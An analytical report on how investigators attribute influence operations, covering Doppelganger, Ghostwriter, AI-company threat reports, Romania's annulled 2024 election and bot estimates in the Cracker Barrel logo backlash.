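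Outside measurements are more modest. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising software with more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had detected. It estimated that SDA's advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions of July 2023 and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is about $2.75 per click and, if all the clicks came from the detected advertisements, about 15 clicks per advertisement. The true number of clicks could be lower if SDA's staff mainly saved screenshots of their successes, or higher if researchers missed many advertisements. A click also does not show that anybody believed the article.

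In 2022 Alaphilippe and colleagues called Doppelganger a sophisticated failure because most of its engagement consisted of fake likes that the operators had bought. They suggested that whoever was funding it should reconsider. They were probably right about the audience but wrong to expect that failure with readers would matter much to the client, since SDA could present exposure of the campaign as evidence of its impact. An SDA document in the affidavit summarised 15 foreign publications about the campaign, including ones by Meta, The Washington Post and Le Monde, as proof that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

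Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that others had overestimated the campaign's impact and that SDA had used countermeasures to strengthen its own position. In an interview with the political scientist Thomas Rid, Lawfare describes this as a "weird constructivist feedback loop", in which believing that a threat is huge helps to make it significant. Investigators who accurately report who runs a campaign can therefore help the contractor get its next budget, especially if they say little about how few people saw the material.

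Still, a contractor with a small audience can keep working and try other methods. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) found that the campaign was still running after the sanctions and relied partly on European companies, some of them German. Recorded Future (2024) judged that SDA was "almost certainly" running a second operation, which used videos with AI-generated voices. VSquare reported that files leaked in 2026 linked SDA and the Presidential Administration to a plan to leave pigs' heads at mosques. A Serbian court had convicted three men of that crime and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. The files and the verdict name different Russian bodies, though they may describe different parts of one chain of command.

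### What "high confidence" means

The most detailed current guide to such judgements comes from Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*. They sort evidence into three kinds:

- Technical evidence consists of traces such as server addresses, certificates and payments.
- Behavioural evidence concerns methods, such as creating Facebook Pages in bulk, using each for one post and abandoning them.
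- Contextual evidence concerns the message, its timing and who benefits from it.

Each kind of evidence can come from public sources, a company's private records or secret intelligence. The guide also covers whether publishing an accusation is legal and ethical, since a government with good evidence may keep quiet to protect a spy.

The three kinds of evidence differ in how easily they can be faked or produced by accident. Many people share a government's opinions without working for it, so contextual evidence alone rarely identifies a sponsor. Technical evidence can be just as weak. In one example, Smith and colleagues examine a website connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Internet Research Agency (IRA). They count it as suspicious that the site shares a server with about 1,700 others and uses free certificates from Let's Encrypt, though they concede that many harmless sites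 do the same. These clues have the same weakness as the phone provider that led Twitter to mistake Venezuelan trolls for the IRA, and adding more of them does not help much. The case for attribution in that example rests mostly on Prigozhin's known connection to the site.

A much more convincing example comes from the think tank ISD. After the EU banned the Russian state outlet RT in 2022, ISD analysts looked for new sites carrying RT's material. They required at least two technical matches with RT's known sites, such as the same server address and Google Analytics account. A shared analytics account is good evidence because whoever controls it receives the site's visitor figures, and strangers seldom share one.

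Investigators then have to say how sure they are, but they don't share a standard scale. In a comparison by Smith and colleagues, a probability of 70% counts as "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale but only "medium" on a scale that many security companies use to exchange data. The guide describes Microsoft's scale as having three grades but lists five. These scales also combine the probability that a claim is true with the quality of the evidence for it. US intelligence agencies separate the two, since an analyst can have excellent evidence that the odds are even. A reader who sees "high confidence" without a definition therefore can't tell whether it means a probability of 60% or 90%.

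How confident an investigator is in an attribution is also a separate question from how involved the state was. For influence operations, Smith and colleagues adapt Jason Healey's ten-step scale of state responsibility, which Facebook had borrowed in 2018. These are the steps that matter most in practice.

| Step | The state's role | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-encouraged | Others run the campaign, and the government encourages it | Officials repeat or endorse its claims |
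| State-shaped | Others run it with some support from the state | Informal contact with officials |
| State-coordinated | The government coordinates and helps others, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| State-ordered | Others run it on the government's orders | Proof of command and control |
| State-executed | The government uses its own staff | Staff and equipment that belong to the state |

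Another step, "state-rogue-conducted", covers officials who act without their government's approval. The evidence for the lowest step in the table is weak, because officials also repeat claims they have merely read and liked.

In 2022, no one could have placed Doppelganger on this scale with much certainty from the public evidence. If the FBI has read Gambashidze's notes correctly, the campaign was "state-ordered". Many other campaigns still can't be placed as precisely. Smith and colleagues applied all three kinds of evidence to a campaign about corruption in Ukraine, and were highly confident only that Russia's role lay somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated".

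### Ghostwriter, Russia and Belarus

Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, first described Ghostwriter in July 2020. The campaign had targeted people in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland since at least March 2017, mostly with stories intended to discredit NATO. Its operators broke into real websites and planted forgeries on them. In April 2020, for example, the website of Poland's War Studies University displayed a fake letter from its commander urging soldiers to resist an American "occupation". The operators then spread such stories under the names of invented journalists and analysts. Mandiant said the campaign served Russian security interests but did not say who ran it.

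In April 2021 Mandiant connected at least part of the campaign to a hacking group it called UNC1151. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", a provisional label for activity that seems to belong together but whose operator is unknown. Influence researchers use a similar label, the "information manipulation set". The French agency VIGINUM developed it, and DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) applies it to foreign influence campaigns. Such labels let analysts collect evidence for years without having to guess which government is responsible.

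Governments named a sponsor before Mandiant published its own conclusion in November 2021. Poland said in June that its services had reliable information tying UNC1151 to Russian intelligence. Germany, whose members of parliament had received the group's phishing emails, followed in September, shortly before a federal election.

| Date in 2021 | Who | Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
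| April | Mandiant | UNC1151 conducts at least part of Ghostwriter | High |
| 6 September | Germany | Russian state hackers, specifically the military intelligence service GRU, are responsible | "Reliable" information, no grade |
| 24 September | European Union | Some member states have associated Ghostwriter with the Russian state | None |
| 16 November | Mandiant | UNC1151 has links to the Belarusian government | High |
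| 16 November | Mandiant | Belarus is at least partly responsible for Ghostwriter | Moderate |
| 16 November | Mandiant | Russia contributed to either | Not ruled out, but no direct evidence |

The EU statement is weaker than the headlines suggested. In it, the EU reported what some members believed, without saying that all 27 had examined the evidence and agreed. The statement therefore adds little to Germany's claim and may largely repeat it.

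Mandiant said that technical evidence, some of which it had observed directly, placed the hackers in Minsk and connected them to the Belarusian military. The group had spied on Belarusian dissidents and journalists, who would interest the Belarusian government more than they would most others. The content also changed after the disputed Belarusian election of August 2020. Of the next 19 Ghostwriter operations, 16 attacked the governments of Lithuania or Poland, which were both sheltering Belarusian opposition figures.

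Mandiant was less sure about who was behind the campaign than about who the hackers worked for, because the claim about the campaign depends on both UNC1151 working for Belarus and UNC1151 supporting Ghostwriter. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that both were true would be 64%. The content of the stories could raise that figure, but it is contextual evidence, and Russia also dislikes the Polish government. Mandiant's lower confidence in the claim about the campaign is a sign of careful work.

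### Can both attributions be right?

The attributions to Belarus and Russia can both be correct in at least three ways. Belarusian officers may have done the hacking while Russians wrote or commissioned some of the stories. The GRU may have trained or directed a unit in Minsk, which would be unsurprising because the two armies are allied. Or Russia may have started the campaign in 2017 and Belarus may have taken over most of it after the 2020 election, when the subject matter changed.

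Some versions of the two claims conflict, though. If Germany meant that GRU officers were themselves the hackers, Mandiant's evidence from Minsk counts against that claim, unless those officers worked there. The same evidence counts against Poland's statement, which tied the hacking group itself to Russia. In February 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team supported the Belarusian explanation, describing UNC1151's members as officers of the Belarusian defence ministry. The Belarusian link to the hackers is now the best supported of the claims on record, while Russian involvement remains plausible but unproved in public.

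Neither Germany nor Mandiant published its decisive evidence, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence to settle the disagreement. Germany may have intercepted messages that Mandiant never saw. It may also have relied on earlier reports that the campaign served Russian interests, though a Belarusian campaign would have served them too. The usual vocabulary makes this harder to discuss because the scale of responsibility rates one state at a time. Analysts could rate each state separately, saying for instance that Belarus "executed" the hacking and that Russia's role is unknown.

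### Planted clues

Some clues point to the wrong country because someone planted them. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces copied from North Korean hackers, and some early analyses blamed North Korea. Researchers discovered the deception when they compared the copied traces with the rest of the program and found that they did not match. US prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU.

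Most operators try to hide their own country rather than frame another. For its network of 200 Twitter accounts, SDA planned to use American servers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location, to "eliminate the possibility of detection" of a Russian footprint. But a forger could have quickly produced the clues that investigators of Doppelganger had in 2022, such as Russian file names, a Russian registrar and pro-Russian articles. Alaphilippe and colleagues were right to leave open the unlikely possibility that someone was framing Russia.

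Documents can also be false, as some were in Ghostwriter. An anonymous leak needs particular care because the source chose what to release and could have hidden a few forgeries among thousands of real files. The SDA material is credible because it agrees with independent evidence. The invoices match published articles, and the material is also consistent with Meta's own records of Doppelganger's Pages and advertisements, which the FBI obtained with a warrant. A forger could have copied old headlines onto new invoices, but could not easily have made Meta's records agree, so a false flag is very unlikely, though not impossible.

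### What an AI company can see

AI companies have recently become another source of attributions. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts. Their users had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, whose index of national sovereignty praises Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being its partner.

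Social media companies see a finished post and the account that published it, but OpenAI could also see the instructions behind the post. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the users told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Such a request is much better evidence of deception than anything in the resulting post, which would read like any other fluent English.

Sometimes the records are almost as revealing as an internal leak. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who ran invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. They asked ChatGPT for posts and for code to automate logins on several platforms, and had it edit work reports that discussed how they avoided detection. Investigators of Doppelganger waited two years for comparable documents. But like SDA's files, work reports written for a superior are more reliable about what the staff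 did than about what they achieved.

A model provider also sees only part of an operation, since it normally can't see who pays the operators, and customers can switch to a competitor. OpenAI reported in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that one group had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. It said the activity came from Russia and "appeared consistent with" the work of a marketing company, but did not name the company or a client. In another case, an account in one operation had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts in an earlier one. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". This caution is sensible, but it usually leaves the sponsor unidentified.

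Outsiders can check part of the August case by reading the posts, asking the listed experts whether they joined the institute, and comparing the institute's research with the work it appears to have copied. They cannot check that the users were in Russia, because the users connected through VPNs and only OpenAI holds the account records. They also cannot see how many conversations OpenAI examined, or whether the ones it described were typical.

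The institute's own role is even harder to establish, because a public relations firm can promote an organisation without running it. The institute disputed Le Monde's reporting on the case in an unsigned statement, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that it left the UNICEF denial unanswered. This response is a good reason to distrust the institute, but it does not establish who owns it.

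Agreement between companies offers some reassurance, but their investigations may not be fully independent. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites. Meta has its own login records, so it could have found errors in OpenAI's account. But it acted after reviewing information from OpenAI, and any mistakes in that information may have carried over into Meta's findings.

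The most useful outside check on the Doppelganger attribution came from the FBI, which could seek warrants and publish its findings in an affidavit. Kedian (2026), in *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too*, writes that the US government has since dismantled what it had built to counter covert foreign influence. Another such affidavit is therefore less likely, just as more attributions are coming from companies whose logs nobody else can read.

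## Romania's annulled election of 2024

The attributions of Doppelganger and Ghostwriter led mainly to sanctions and public accusations. In Romania, a claim about coordinated accounts helped to cancel a presidential election.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who declared a campaign budget of zero, was polling below 1% at the start of November 2024 but won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. On 28 November the security services briefed the Supreme Council of National Defence on his TikTok campaign. The Constitutional Court nevertheless validated the result on 2 December, according to the case-law database Election Judgments. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the services' notes on 4 December. Two days later the court unanimously annulled the whole electoral process (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024, press release). The authorities barred Georgescu from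 the May 2025 rerun, which the pro-European Nicușor Dan won with 53.6%, according to the University of Oxford.

### What the notes alleged

Iohannis released five notes. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) covers the accounts and payments, and its *Note No. 2* (2024) adds cyberattacks. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* covers hired influencers, and the Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) describes Russia's methods and motives. The fifth note came from the agency that runs the state's communications networks. The table sorts the main allegations by the kind of claim they could support.

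| Allegation | Made by | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote | Domestic intelligence | Coordination |
| 797 of them dated from 2016 and had been almost inactive until 11 November | Domestic intelligence | Coordination, possibly deception |
| A Telegram channel told supporters which videos, hashtags and emoji to post | Domestic intelligence | Coordination |
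| The channel explained how to pass off copied videos as original | Domestic intelligence | Deception of TikTok |
| More than 100 influencers were paid to describe an ideal president, mostly without knowing whom they were helping | Interior ministry | Coordination and deception |
| Apparently fake accounts named Georgescu in the comments | Interior ministry | Coordination and deception |
| A company called FA Agency offered influencers €1,000 for a video | Domestic intelligence | Operator |
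| Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian, paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu | Domestic intelligence, confirmed by TikTok | Sponsor |
| A state actor "allegedly" coordinated the accounts | Domestic intelligence | Sponsor |
| The influencer campaign was identical to a Russian one in Ukraine | Interior ministry | Sponsor, by resemblance |
| Over 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems suggested a state-sponsored attacker | Domestic intelligence | Sponsor of a separate operation |

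The Telegram channel is the best evidence of coordination, because it contained the actual instructions. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) also describes Telegram as an unofficial command hub for the campaign. But the channel had only 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so it probably did not direct 25,000 accounts before the vote.

The Romanian Intelligence Service did not explain how it had identified the 25,000 accounts, and the figures it obtained from TikTok were much smaller. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the same campaign hashtag on all their videos. It said 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, and it associated most of the others with real people who had posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had posted 2,912 comments with a particular string of emoji, but 23% of those comments came from Georgescu's official account.

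The service also reported that the 25,000 accounts shared no IP addresses, and took this as a sign of a skilled, deliberate operation. But unconnected supporters would mostly have separate addresses too. A complete lack of sharing would be a little odd even among them, since families share a router and mobile networks put many customers behind one address. The service published no data that would let anyone check the claim.

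The evidence from the 797 old accounts is also ambiguous. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) objects that the accounts are older than the TikTok name. They may have come from Musical.ly, an app whose users TikTok took over in 2018. A dormant account that becomes active before an election could belong to a sleeper network or to someone newly interested in politics. Judging which is likelier would require knowing how many ordinary Romanian accounts became active in the same two weeks.

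The Romanian Intelligence Service made the claim about a state actor in a list of conclusions based partly on information from TikTok. The list includes no evidence for the claim and no level of confidence. In the same list, the service also reported that the campaign used no bot farms on TikTok, that no technical fingerprints connected the devices, and that TikTok believed the participants were "basically coordinated volunteers".

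Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports* says that only one of the five notes, the one from foreign intelligence, gives Russia a significant role. That note explains why Russia might want to interfere in Romania and how it has interfered elsewhere, but it does not connect any of Georgescu's TikTok accounts to Russia. The state news agency Agerpres put "target of Russian hybrid actions" next to the financing of Georgescu's campaign in the headline of *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), and a reader could easily have taken the two for one finding.

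The domestic intelligence service wrote that it had no clear data on who carried out the cyberattacks, and the communications agency found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data. Even proof that Russia had attacked the servers would not show who was posting on TikTok.

### Influencers who did not know their candidate

The influencers were real people with real followers, but they were paid to read out a script, so they were neither genuine supporters nor fake accounts, the two usual categories. A client had advertised the job on FameUp, a Romanian marketplace for influencers, at about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers. The videos listed the qualities of a good president under hashtags such as #EchilibruSiVerticalitate ("balance and verticality") but named no candidate. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. At the advertised rate, paying once for all 8 million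 of the influencers' followers would have cost about €31,000.

Viewers did not know that these influencers had been paid, and most of the influencers did not know the campaign was connected to Georgescu. The useful evidence of this deception was the job description and the payment records. A bot detector would have correctly classified the influencers as human, and a similarity network would have correctly linked them because they used the same hashtags and much the same script, but neither result would have revealed the deception. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour might have covered the commenters, but it would not obviously have covered the influencers, because they used no false identities.

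The interior ministry tried to infer the sponsor from the method. It called the campaign "identical" to "Brother next to Brother", a campaign it said Russia had run in Ukraine. Its reason was that in both cases the organisers gave small influencers detailed scripts and later deleted their traces. But detailed scripts are normal in advertising. The two campaigns also paid differently, since the Ukrainian one offered a flat $17 per item.

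According to a partisan blog post, francezul's *French tango in Bucharest*, the Romanian press reported that tax authorities had traced payments for the influencers to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate for president. The post calls this a campaign to boost Georgescu, but the payments alone can't show that. The videos named nobody, so the party may have wanted to help its own candidate, and someone else may have used the comments to attach Georgescu's name. In that case, the campaign had two operators, and only one has been traced. Either way, if the tax authorities were right, the resemblance to the Ukrainian campaign was misleading about who paid the influencers.

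The French agency VIGINUM left this out of its report *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), which other writers have often cited as confirmation of the Romanian notes. The report is only partly independent of the notes, because VIGINUM based its account of TikTok mainly on them, press investigations and statements by TikTok. Its main original contribution concerns FA Agency, the company offering €1,000 a video.

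Le Monde found that FA Agency was a front for Gambling Media Group, which markets online casinos. VIGINUM then found that FA Agency's website shared an IP address with that of another apparent shell company, Influe UE Agency. Both sites also contained the same disguised email address, which decodes to an address at Influe's domain. This is much stronger evidence of a connection than a shared IP address, since unrelated companies rarely publish each other's contact details. Job advertisements and a street address in Kyiv connected Gambling Media Group to a Ukrainian advertising agency whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia.

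This evidence doesn't clear Russia, because a marketing company can work for clients whose politics its owner dislikes. VIGINUM correctly concluded that the sponsor remained unknown.

Peșchir's payments are the clearest evidence about a sponsor, but they concern a different group of influencers, who backed Georgescu openly. Prosecutors accused him of 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare, which describes him as formally charged. An article carried by ChainCatcher reports that he had not been formally charged, and that he says he is a fan of Georgescu and enjoys tipping influencers with his own money. The domestic intelligence service considered his lifestyle too expensive for his known business. That may justify investigating where his money came from, but it isn't evidence that a foreign state supplied it.

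### What TikTok removed

In late November TikTok removed 78 accounts that promoted Georgescu. They were based mainly in Romania and had 1,781 followers in total, according to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers. On 3 December TikTok told the European Parliament that it had dismantled two "very small" networks aimed at Romania.

TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,199 fake accounts, about 350 times the size of the one supporting Georgescu. InfoRadar (2025), a website of the Romanian defence ministry, points out that TikTok removed this network only after the first round. TikTok's failure to find much by 3 December was therefore poor evidence that little coordinated activity had taken place.

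The new number may not confirm the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence note, because the two groups of accounts may be quite different. TikTok said that the network it identified promoted the nationalist party AUR and, "to a lesser extent", Georgescu, who was running against AUR's leader, George Simion. InfoRadar, by contrast, writes that the six networks TikTok removed between September and December had supported several candidates, "especially" Georgescu. Comparing the two lists of accounts would show how far they overlap, but neither the intelligence service nor TikTok has published its list.

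TikTok told the authorities about one Russian connection, a network that was affiliated with the state outlet Sputnik and targeted users in Romania and Moldova. The intelligence note does not specify whether the network promoted Georgescu.

### Looking for coordination in videos

Outsiders would have struggled to test the claims. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* shows what is possible with good data. It analysed 1.35 million videos about the US election that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024.

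The team used similarity networks developed for Twitter to compare hashtag sequences, posting times (in five-minute intervals) and advertised websites, but needed new methods for sound and pictures. Software transcribed the speech in each video and turned the text into embeddings. The team linked two accounts only if they had posted videos with matching speech in the same second at least twice. The rule for pictures was similar and required a visual similarity score above 0.9. The team then kept the accounts with the most and strongest links, often the top 2%, and inspected them by hand.

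In August, 68 accounts posted identical hashtag sequences. Their usernames all began with the name of the same presidential candidate, their videos carried the same watermark, and more than a third of the videos had computer-generated voices. In September, another 42 accounts posted identical speech over different pictures, much of it apparently in a clone of a candidate's voice. Twitter methods that compare text would probably have missed these 42 accounts.

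Keeping the top 2% always flags some accounts, even if none are coordinated, so the findings relied heavily on manual inspection. Synchronised posting also flagged people selling merchandise for both parties, accounts posting stock-market videos, and appeals for donations to families in Gaza. The team had no labelled TikTok operations to test against, so the method's precision and recall are unknown.

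Several of the signals that work best on Twitter are missing on TikTok or mean something else there. Shared reposts were the strongest single trace in the tests on Twitter campaigns, but reposts were rare in the TikTok data and hard to obtain through the company's research interface. TikTok recommends videos largely according to what people watch and like, so a campaign can reach millions of people without its accounts interacting with each other. Copying is also part of the platform's culture. When the team linked accounts that had added their own clips to the same videos, using "duets" or "stitches", it found ordinary people arguing about politics.

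Comments were no more useful, since people who comment on the same popular video tend to write similar things, and the team found no substantial evidence of coordination in the wording. This is a serious limitation for the Romanian case, because the 27,199 accounts mostly posted comments, as did the accounts that attached Georgescu's name to the influencers' videos. The method would probably also have missed many of the Telegram volunteers, because they had instructions to alter the videos they copied, and people posting by hand rarely post in the same second.

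A later Romanian study shows how hard comments are to interpret. Expert Forum (2026), a Bucharest think tank, found that 52% of 68,400 comments on viral political videos in April and May 2026 belonged to clusters of duplicates. It also found that 53.1% of the followers of the accounts behind such videos had never posted a video. Neither figure necessarily indicates coordination, because many people use TikTok only to watch, and thousands of strangers may independently comment "Bravo!" or post a heart. Taking the same measurements for non-political videos, such as cooking videos, would show how unusual these figures are.

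### Did the court need a foreign culprit?

The court's defenders can accept most of these criticisms because its stated reasons did not depend on Russian involvement. Radio Moldova's *Romania's Constitutional Court cancels 2024 presidential election* reports that the judges found irregularities at every stage that distorted the vote, undermined equal opportunities between candidates and broke campaign finance rules. An undeclared million euros would break those finance rules whether it came from Brașov or Moscow. OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, quotes the court as saying that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies".

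This is a good argument, though a limited one. Georgescu had declared no spending, TikTok had confirmed Peșchir's payments, and most of the influencers' videos were not labelled as advertising. None of these facts depends on attributing the campaign to a state, and some do not depend on proof that the accounts were coordinated.

Many people still understood the ruling as a finding about foreign interference. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes it that way, and the abstract of a law article, *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), presents it as a response to revelations about foreign disinformation. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because the court had validated the same result on 2 December and reversed its decision only after Iohannis published the notes.

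Even without Russia, the case for annulment must still meet the harder test of showing that the violations were serious enough to cancel an election. The third-placed candidate received 19.15%, so Georgescu would have missed the runoff only if about one in six of his voters had stayed at home, or somewhat fewer if they had switched to the candidates just behind him. Nobody has shown that the unlawful part of the campaign won him that many votes.

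The notes conflict on whether the coordinated campaign secured Georgescu's victory. The domestic service wrote that it had "managed to ensure his victory". The interior ministry had identified no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and wrote that views surged to hundreds of millions after 25 November, when the first round was over. The domestic service also gave another explanation for Georgescu's reach, that TikTok had failed to label his videos as political and so restricted them less than his rivals'. TikTok called the accusation of unequal treatment "categorically false".

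Some evidence suggests that such a campaign could have worked. VIGINUM cites figures showing that Georgescu's followers and views tripled in the two weeks before the vote. It also describes an experiment by the Romanian news outlet Recorder, in which a few thousand fake accounts were enough to get a test account recommended to real users. But VIGINUM acknowledges that being seen more often does not by itself explain why people vote for a candidate.

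Courts have a reason to accept indirect evidence of a hidden campaign's effect, such as the number of people who saw the unlawful videos before voting. Defenders of the annulment could argue that nobody can ever prove how many votes such a campaign won, so demanding that proof would make the remedy useless. But this doesn't justify accepting almost no evidence. The court could have asked the services for the list of 25,000 accounts and had an independent expert examine a random sample, as an auditor could have done with Twitter's list of Russian trolls.

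The procedure gave little opportunity to challenge the evidence. The services had revised some of the notes as late as 4 December, according to Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections*, and the court ruled two days later. A platform can restore a wrongly removed account after an appeal, but a new election cannot reproduce the candidates, voters and circumstances of the annulled one. Annulling an election therefore calls for stronger proof than removing an account does, and the accused should at least have a chance to challenge that proof. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning in a democratic state".

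The published evidence indicated that supporters had organised themselves and that somebody had paid for undeclared advertising. It did not establish that a foreign state was responsible or that the unlawful campaigning had changed the result.

### The case in late 2026

Georgescu is now on trial, but the trial may reveal little about the TikTok campaign. When prosecutors first accused him of six offences in February 2025, VSquare noted that none concerned the campaign. The High Court cleared the way for the trial on 6 August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others are charged with acting against the constitutional order. Stoian calls this the attempted coup case (2026, *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan*). The second hearing took place on 28 September.

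Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* cites an investigation by the General Prosecutor's Office as confirmation that Russia financed "a veritable ecosystem of manipulation" aimed at Romanian voters. Russia may well have done so, but that would not show that it ran or paid for the accounts described in the notes.

The European Commission is better placed to see TikTok's records. On 5 December 2024 it ordered the company to preserve data related to elections (Bâtcă, 2024), and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. But the proceedings concern TikTok's own duties, so even a decision against the company would not have to identify who ran the accounts.

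The argument over the ruling resumed in November 2026, when AUR published its own report on the annulment. The presidency replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). President Dan then said that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). On the second anniversary of the ruling, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that the promised official account had still not appeared.

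## Cracker Barrel's "bots" and X's country labels

The Romanian intelligence service never published its list of 25,000 accounts. Companies that monitor social media for brands seldom publish their lists of accounts either, though newspapers often report their percentages as findings. In August 2025, three of these companies analyzed the argument about Cracker Barrel's logo, and their estimates of the share that came from bots or fake accounts ranged from a fifth to a half.

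Cracker Barrel is an American chain of country-style restaurants. On 19 August it introduced a simpler logo, without the old man leaning on a barrel or the words "Old Country Store". Many people on social media objected, including Donald Trump Jr., and some threatened a boycott, as Fortune (2025) reported. About a week later the company said it would bring the old logo back.

### Five percentages for one logo

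PeakMetrics, a company that tracks online narratives, found signs of automation in 44.5% of a sample of posts on X, which became the most quoted figure. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by investingLive (2025), Cracker Barrel hired Washington consultants three days into the backlash, and they blamed fake accounts for 32% to 37% of the online criticism. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis* gives a figure of 21%.

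| Who measured | Share | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 44.5% likely automated | 52,000 sampled posts on X | First 24 hours |
| PeakMetrics | 49% likely automated | About 1,000 boycott posts | First 24 hours |
| PeakMetrics | 24% with signs of automation | More than 2 million posts | 19 August to 5 September |
| Cracker Barrel's consultants | 32–37% driven by fake accounts | Online criticism of the company | The days after the announcement |
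| Cyabra | 21% fake | Thousands of profiles, particularly on X | No exact dates given |

These figures could all be correct, because the companies counted different things. PeakMetrics counted posts and looked for automation, while Cyabra counted profiles and looked for fake ones, which a person can run by hand. If 21% of the profiles were fake and each posted three times as often as a real one, they would have written 44% of the posts. But the two companies may also have flagged largely different accounts. Comparing their lists would show whether they did, but neither company includes a list or a false-positive rate in its public findings. Cyabra sends a fuller report to people who fill in a form.

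PeakMetrics also used a fairly loose threshold, counting everything it rated "likely" or higher for bot activity, according to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*. PR Daily says the signs of bot activity included duplicate messages, repeated reposting and posting nearly round the clock. It correctly reports that 44.5% of the posts "were bots or could be bots", but also writes that about half of the outcry "was fake".

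PeakMetrics' own numbers give a reason to doubt one of those signs, identical phrasing. It says 70% of the boycott posts used identical phrasing, which it calls a clear marker of templated content, but it flagged only 49% of the boycott posts as likely automated. If both figures cover the same posts, at least 21% of them used identical phrasing without being flagged. The most likely explanation is that people were copying a slogan, as people in a boycott do.

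The number of boycott posts was also small. Gizmodo puts it at about 1,000, so PeakMetrics flagged about 490. Gizmodo also says some accounts posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times each. At that rate, 25 to 49 accounts could have produced all the flagged posts.

Ordinary error rates could make one of PeakMetrics' main figures far too high. Suppose its software caught 80% of automated posts and wrongly flagged 20% of human ones. The true share of automated posts would then be about 41% on the first day, close to the reported 44.5%, but only about 7% over the whole period, far below the reported 24%. These error rates are hypothetical because nobody has published the real ones, but hand checks of Botometer's flags found much worse performance.

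The comparison between the two periods gives PeakMetrics some support. If the software wrongly flagged the same share of human posts throughout, that share cannot have been much above 24%, so errors alone would not explain the 44.5% flagged on the first day. Either there were more bots that day, or the people who reacted first were unusually active political users who looked more like bots.

### Joining in and starting it

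PeakMetrics found that human-run accounts, such as @amuse and @PlanetOfMemes, were among the first accounts with many followers to call the logo "woke", and that bots then amplified the complaint. It writes that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction, but they manufactured its scale". It found no evidence that a foreign state was involved.

An article from Nation's Restaurant News, reposted by the blog MultiCultClassics (2025), dropped that distinction. Its headline says that bots drove the controversy, and it includes an analyst's claim that bots "lit the match". That claim is wrong if PeakMetrics correctly identified who posted first.

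The weaker claim, that bots manufactured the scale of the backlash, also needs more evidence than a percentage of posts, because that percentage counts a post nobody reads the same as one by Donald Trump Jr. Measuring the bots' effect would require knowing how many real people complained because of them.

Cyabra's engagement figures suggest that the fake profiles may have had a modest effect. Cyabra says their content had 4,452,000 potential views and drew 3,268 direct engagements from genuine profiles, or about one for every 1,360 potential views. It also says the fake profiles wrote "hundreds of posts and comments", while PeakMetrics counted more than 2 million posts in total.

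Cyabra also links the fake profiles to a 10.5% fall in Cracker Barrel's share price between 20 and 22 August, because the profiles were most active then. But real criticism peaked at the same time, and investors may have disliked the new logo or feared losing customers, so the timing doesn't show what caused the fall.

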